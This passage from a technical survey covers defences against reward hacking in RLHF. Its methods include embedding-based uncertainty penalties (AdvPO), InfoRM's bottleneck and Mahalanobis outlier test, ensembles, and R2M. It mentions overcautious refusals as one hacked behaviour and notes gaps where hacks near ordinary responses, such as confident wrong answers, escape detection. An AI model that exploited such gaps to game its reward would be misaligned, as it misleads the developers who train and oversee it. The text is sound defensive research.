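Zhang and colleagues suggest using their gibberish for adversarial training too, but did not try it. Any such method can only correct the errors its search finds, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that theirs makes a reward model robust to every variation. They think a guarantee would have to come from the latent space, where a single bound could cover a whole region of possible texts.

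## Keeping the optimiser near the data in embedding space

A developer can keep the policy away from a reward model's errors instead of correcting them. To do this, the developer reduces a response's reward more the further its embedding is from those in the reward model's training data. The ordinary KL penalty has the same purpose, but it measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

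### A penalty for untested directions

With a linear head, we can calculate how much the comparisons reveal about any response's score. For each rated pair, let d be the chosen embedding minus the rejected one. Then define

M = I + Σ dd′

Here dd′ is the outer product of d with itself, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of d times the j-th. The identity matrix I stands for what we assume before seeing any comparisons. The uncertainty of a response with embedding v is

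u(v) = √(v′M⁻¹v)

The uncertainty is small if v points in directions where many rated pairs differ, and large if v extends far in a direction where none do.

In the worked example with responses A to D, the only pair gave d = (0.8, −0.8). The table shows each response's score after one training step, minus 0.7 times the uncertainty.

| Response | Score | Uncertainty | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
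| A (chosen) | 0.32 | 0.93 | −0.33 |
| B (rejected) | −0.32 | 0.93 | −0.97 |
| C (close to A) | 0.24 | 0.89 | −0.39 |
| D (far from the others) | 1.20 | 2.54 | −0.58 |

A now comes first and C second. D falls from first place to third, ahead only of the response that the rater rejected.

The multiplier has to suit the size of the weights. After one step, any multiplier above 0.58 puts D behind both A and C. After two steps, D's lead is larger but the uncertainties are the same, so the multiplier has to be above 0.98 to put D behind both.

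D may also deserve its high score. The weights (1.4, 0.6) fit the rater's choice as well as (0.4, −0.4) do, and they give D a score of 4.2. The penalty is the same under either set of weights. Asking a rater to compare D with A once would help settle the question and lower D's uncertainty from 2.54 to 1.34. The formula is therefore also useful for deciding which labels to collect.

A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes the true reward is linear. A vector at (10, −10) scores 8 and has an uncertainty of 9.4, so its penalised score is 1.4, higher than that of any of the four responses. More pairs like the first would lower the vector's uncertainty. Many comparisons between short and medium answers would likewise give very long answers a low uncertainty, even if longer answers are better only up to a point.

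### Using the penalty in reinforcement learning

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of penalty to the last-layer embeddings of an already trained reward model. This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who searched for gibberish. They prove that, with a chosen probability, the learned reward differs from the true one by at most b·u(v) plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. Because b is unknown in practice, they tried several values.

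The calculation takes little compute. A developer inverts M once, and each response then takes about 17 million multiplications for an embedding of 4,096 numbers, whereas a seven-billion-parameter model needs several billion to process a single token.

However, Zhang and colleagues build M from the chosen and rejected embeddings separately, without subtracting one from the other. Their M therefore includes directions that appeared in the data but that the comparisons never tested. Suppose the dataset compares A and B 100 times. None of these comparisons gives information about raising the total of the two numbers, which is what makes D unusual. D's uncertainty stays at 2.13 if M is built from pair differences, but falls to 0.32 if it is built from separate embeddings. In a real dataset, anything that both answers to a prompt share, such as their subject, could look well tested for the same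 reason.

Their training method, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), applies the penalty to the policy as a whole. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of some reference responses, such as answers that people preferred. Among all the weights that are plausible given the data, AdvPO finds those that make the policy look worst relative to the references. The policy then maximises

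w·g − b√(g′M⁻¹g)

minus the usual KL penalty. Subtracting a reference makes sense because comparisons determine only differences between scores. In the worked example, most of A's uncertainty comes from the total of its two numbers, which C shares. Relative to A, the uncertainty of C is only 0.09, while that of D is 1.64.

Averaging also makes the penalty milder. If half the responses differ from the references in one direction and half differ equally in the opposite direction, g is zero and there is no penalty. This is reasonable for a linear reward, because the errors cancel too, but they may not cancel for a curved reward.

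Zhang and colleagues first tested the uncertainty measure with gold models of 13 billion parameters and proxies of 7 billion. They deliberately mislabelled 30 per cent of the pairs and used no KL penalty, which encourages over-optimisation. As the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew, the uncertainty rose for both chatbot answers and summaries of Reddit posts. Disagreement among three smaller reward models tracked the gap less reliably on summaries, and using five didn't help. Under AdvPO, the gold score did not fall and the uncertainty remained stable.

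They then trained policies on human preferences and compared them on 200 chat prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its judgements were inconsistent or tied. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| AdvPO's opponent | Chat, wins–losses | Summaries, wins–losses |
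|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| Uncertainty penalty on each response | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Penalty from three smaller reward models | 43.0–30.5 | 77–20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

These experiments also used a KL penalty, so the uncertainty penalty seems to provide some further benefit. On summaries, though, much of AdvPO's advantage came from the reference responses. When PPO used them too, AdvPO's lead shrank to 16 prompts in 100, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The way Zhang and colleagues chose the final models may also have helped AdvPO. For PPO, they kept the version with the highest proxy reward, which over-optimisation can inflate. For AdvPO, they also checked that the uncertainty had stopped rising.

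### An embedding with an information bottleneck

In an early version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe their uncertainty estimate as a Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the data's spread. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also use one, but first train an embedding meant to contain little besides what predicts preferences.

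Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses a language model's hidden state to 128 or 256 numbers, adds random noise to them, and computes the score from the result. For each of these numbers, the network chooses a mean μ and a noise level σ that depend on the text. Training adds a cost to the Bradley-Terry loss:

β Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

This penalty is β times the KL divergence between the noisy numbers and standard normal noise. A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the penalty, but it carries no information about the text. A number with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has a KL divergence of 2.3, so it adds 0.23 when β is 0.1. The network should therefore keep a piece of information only if it lowers the preference loss by more than it adds to the penalty, an arrangement called an information bottleneck.

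A bottleneck can remove information about the subject of a question, because the subject usually doesn't help predict which answer a rater chose. It is less likely to remove information about length if raters tend to choose long answers, because length then predicts the labels. Even so, policies trained on InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained on an ordinary reward model. Perhaps length predicted preferences too weakly to be worth keeping once the vector contained better predictors.

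InfoRM was usually about as accurate as an ordinary reward model on comparisons like those in its training data. On four other benchmarks, it was 0.4 to 6.2 points more accurate, depending on the benchmark and the underlying language model.

### Hacked responses as outliers

Miao and colleagues collect responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning and compute the mean m and covariance matrix S of their InfoRM embeddings. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response with embedding z is

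D(z) = √((z − m)′S⁻¹(z − m))

Under Mahalanobis distance, if a coordinate is uncorrelated with the others and has a standard deviation of 0.1 among the earlier responses, moving 1 unit along it counts as a distance of 10. If the standard deviation is 3, the same move counts as 0.33. Straight-line distance counts both moves as 1. In an experiment with one model and dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from ordinary ones, while straight-line distance and cosine similarity left them mixed together.

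Developers can also use the distance in a statistical test. If the earlier embeddings follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the embedding has coordinates. A developer can calculate p, the chance that an ordinary response would be at least this far from the mean. Miao and colleagues flag a response when p is below 0.01 and use the share of flagged responses to measure how badly a policy is hacking its reward. With an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

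GPT-4 labelled each response to check whether the outliers were hacked. It counted a response as hacked if it badly repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses had much larger distances than other responses from the same policies. This is good evidence that responses with those three faults tend to be outliers, though a reader would usually notice these faults anyway. The labels did not cover flattery or invented citations, so the experiment doesn't show whether responses with those faults are outliers too.

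The test can also miss hacks that stay close to ordinary responses. With 128 coordinates, D² averages 128 for ordinary responses, and the test flags values above about 168. If a policy made its answers three standard deviations more confident and changed nothing else, D² would rise by 9 on average, and the test would flag only about 4 per cent of these answers, compared with 1 per cent of ordinary ones. A shift in one direction would need to be about six standard deviations for the test to flag around half of the answers. Miao and colleagues transform the embeddings before testing to make hacked responses stand out more, so their version may be more sensitive. Small shifts matter because ordinary training seems more likely to make answers somewhat overconfident than to produce gibberish.

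The test also depends on the bottleneck. In the embedding space of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Zhang and colleagues' results, which came from ordinary reward models, do not necessarily conflict with this. They tested whether uncertainty rises with the gap between proxy and gold scores, which is different from identifying individual responses with one of three faults.

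### From outlier test to penalty

Miao and colleagues then subtract γD(z) from the reward during training, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. They describe this as equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which optimises the lowest reward consistent with the data. The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that the reward is linear and that the true weights lie within a known region around the fitted ones. The pair differences determine the region's shape.
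2. For each response, use the weights in this region that give it the lowest score. This subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty like u(v) from the fitted score.
3. Assume that the two responses in every pair are independent samples from the starting policy, with embeddings that average zero. The matrix of pair differences is then about twice the matrix for single responses, so one can replace the other.
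4. Measure distance from the average response instead of from zero.

The third step is the weakest. Two answers to one prompt share a subject, so their embeddings are not independent. The shared part cancels in the pair differences but not in S. InfoRM also computes its score with a small neural network, which need not be linear. The argument is a good reason to try the penalty, but "equivalent" seems too strong.

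If the head is linear, the penalty's effect depends heavily on the size of γ. Let s be the standard deviation of the scores of ordinary responses. A response at distance D can score at most sD above the average, so after the penalty its advantage is at most (s − γ)D. If γ is larger than s, no response can beat the average one, but if γ is smaller, the penalised score can rise without limit in the best direction. Subtracting γD² instead would allow a moderate move, with the best distance at s/(2γ).

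Miao and colleagues got their best results with γ = 0.1, which is probably well below s. The penalty may work anyway because a policy can reach only the embeddings of text it can write, and because a neural network's score can level off. It might be much less effective against gradient ascent on the embedding vector itself.

They also compared their penalty directly with a KL penalty, using InfoRM as the reward model for both. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the distance penalty won and lost, as judged by GPT-4.

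| Language model | Helpfulness, wins–losses | Harmlessness, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0–13.0 | 30.0–24.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.4–16.8 | 32.0–26.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7–15.9 | 33.3–27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2–17.0 | 31.6–27.5 |

The advantage is large on helpfulness and small on harmlessness. Miao and colleagues were testing their own method, but the comparison looks reasonably fair because they chose the strength of the KL penalty from eight values.

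The bottleneck alone was less effective. On harmlessness, with Llama 3 as the policy, InfoRM without any penalty won 25.1 per cent of comparisons against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and lost 27.3 per cent. With Qwen2.5 it won 29.7 per cent and lost 37.8 per cent. A better embedding therefore doesn't remove the need to limit the policy.

### Ensembles that share an embedding

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response, and how much their scores differ gives another estimate of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests two cautious ways of combining the scores. One uses the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. If three models give a response 1.2, 0.9 and −1.5, the average is 0.2 but the lowest score is −1.5.

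Embedding-based heads make large experiments with ensembles practical. Sun and colleagues trained 12,000 small models in under a day on one machine without a graphics card. They built ensembles by averaging the scores of ten boosted-tree heads or ten neural-network heads. The ensembles improved performance significantly, but the gains shrank as the labels became more accurate and were small when fewer than 5 per cent of labels were wrong. Tree heads generally gained more than neural-network heads.

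Averaging removes only errors that differ between heads. Suppose each head's error has a shared part with variance S and an individual part with variance N. The average of K heads then has an error variance of

S + N/K

If S and N are both 1, averaging ten heads reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.1, and adding more heads cannot bring it below 1. Suppose quality also has a variance of 1, and quality and error are independent and normal. By the earlier formula for best-of-n, the real share of an apparent gain then rises from 33 to 48 per cent, and approaches 50 per cent as more heads are added. Flexible heads probably overfit wrong labels in somewhat different ways, which would explain why averaging helps most when labels are noisy.

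Heads on the same frozen embedding share large errors. If the embedding gives two responses the same vector, every head gives them the same score, so the ensemble shows no disagreement about which is better.

The heads' predictions can also agree along directions that no comparison has tested. Gradient descent changes a linear head's weights only along the differences between the embeddings in each training pair. If every head starts from zero, they all end up giving zero weight to any direction at right angles to all of those differences.

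In the worked example, every linear head that starts from zero ranks D first. Random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 would make D's lead over A vary by less than 0.2 around 0.88 after one step, so almost every head would still rank D above A. The uncertainty formula avoids this mistake because it treats an untested weight as unknown, but it can't recover information that the embedding lacks.

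Varying the embeddings as well as the heads across the ensemble should help. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) cites earlier research in which ensembles of last layers gave limited improvements in best-of-n. Ensembles whose members also had light changes inside the network did about as well as ensembles of fully trained models. Embeddings from different language models would vary even more, and Bukharin and colleagues found that most weaknesses did not transfer between the reward models they attacked. But the developer would then have to run several large models on every response.

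### Rewards that follow the policy

Distance penalties keep the policy near the data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead changes the reward model as the policy moves. Its method, R2M, combines the reward model's embedding with the policy's hidden states for the same response. Early in training, the score depends mostly on the reward model's embedding, and the policy's hidden states gradually get more weight.

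After each policy update, R2M takes the responses to each prompt that the reward model scored highest and lowest, and trains on them as a chosen and rejected pair. This takes little compute because only the head and the layer that combines the two inputs need training.

R2M needs no new human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that adding R2M to a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the win rate on a standard chatbot test by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent, or by 2.9 to 6.1 per cent after correcting for length. On summaries, the win rate rose by 6.3 per cent.

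However, the new training pairs come from the reward model's own ranking. If it gives its highest score to a flattering wrong answer, R2M trains it to score that answer even higher relative to the others. Another term in the loss pushes the scores in each group apart so that one response stands out, even if all of them are equally good. Grouping similar scores, as Viswanathan and colleagues do, has the opposite effect.

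The paper's theory also suggests a limited benefit when the policy has moved far. It bounds the error of an ordinary reward model by

C + LΔ

where Δ measures how far the policy's responses have shifted, and C and L are constants. R2M multiplies C by √(1 − κ), where κ is between 0 and 1, and leaves the second term unchanged. If C = 1, LΔ = 5 and κ = 0.5, the bound falls only from 6 to about 5.7. The experiments show that the policy's hidden states help, but the theorem doesn't show that they solve the problem of drift.

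### Auditing the policy during training

A developer can also use an embedding to audit a policy without changing its reward. Miao and colleagues applied InfoRM's outlier test to a Llama 2 policy trained with an ordinary reward model, and used the share of flagged responses to decide when to stop training. The resulting policy was much better than the one from the full training run, and on both datasets tested it beat a policy trained with a KL penalty.

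With a penalty, the policy earns more reward by lowering its measured distance, so training may favour hacks that lie close to ordinary responses. An audit has the advantage of not creating this incentive, although a developer who tries many training runs and keeps the one with the fewest flags would reintroduce some of it. An audit that uses the outlier test would still miss most of the confident answers, so those would not stop the training.

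### Compared with the KL penalty

With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The penalty therefore depends on how likely the starting policy was to write a response. If one answer was originally 1,000 times less likely than another, it needs a reward 6.9β higher to become equally likely, which is only about 0.35 when β is 0.05. A correct answer in an unusual style needs the same extra reward as a nonsensical answer that was equally unlikely.

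An embedding penalty can treat these two cases differently. The unusual answer keeps most of its reward if its embedding is close to those of ordinary answers, while the nonsense probably loses more. This may be why Miao and colleagues' distance penalty did so much better than the KL penalty on helpfulness, where there are many good ways to answer.

KL and distance penalties also differ when a policy gives a very high-scoring bad response only occasionally. Kwa and colleagues showed that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain a lot of proxy reward this way with almost no KL divergence. A distance penalty on each response is harder to avoid, because giving the bad response half as often halves both the average penalty and the average gain. The policy therefore benefits only if the response's extra score exceeds its penalty.

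| Defence | What it measures | Main extra cost | Good responses it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | How much the policy's probabilities have changed | Running the starting policy on each response | Answers that the starting policy rarely wrote |
| Uncertainty penalty | Distance in directions that the rated data cover poorly | One small matrix calculation per response | Answers that are good in ways raters never compared |
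| InfoRM's distance penalty | Distance from the starting policy's responses in a compressed embedding | Training a new reward model | Answers much better than any the starting policy gave |
| Ensemble penalty | Disagreement between reward models | Training and running each member | Good answers that the members score differently |
| R2M | No distance; the reward changes with the policy | Updating part of the reward model at every step | None directly |

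None of these defences reliably catches a fluent, confident answer with one wrong fact. The starting policy might easily have written it, its embedding is close to that of the correct answer, and reward models that share a weakness would all score it highly.

Penalties centred on the starting policy can also hold back real improvement, because a policy has to move away from its old answers to give much better ones. AdvPO reduces this problem by measuring distance from reference responses, which can be better than anything the policy wrote before training. On summaries, where the references were good, AdvPO with references won 74 of 100 comparisons against AdvPO without them and lost 17. Ackermann and colleagues tested periodically resetting the centre of a KL penalty to the current policy. But if the policy has already begun to exploit the reward, a reset centres the penalty on that behaviour.
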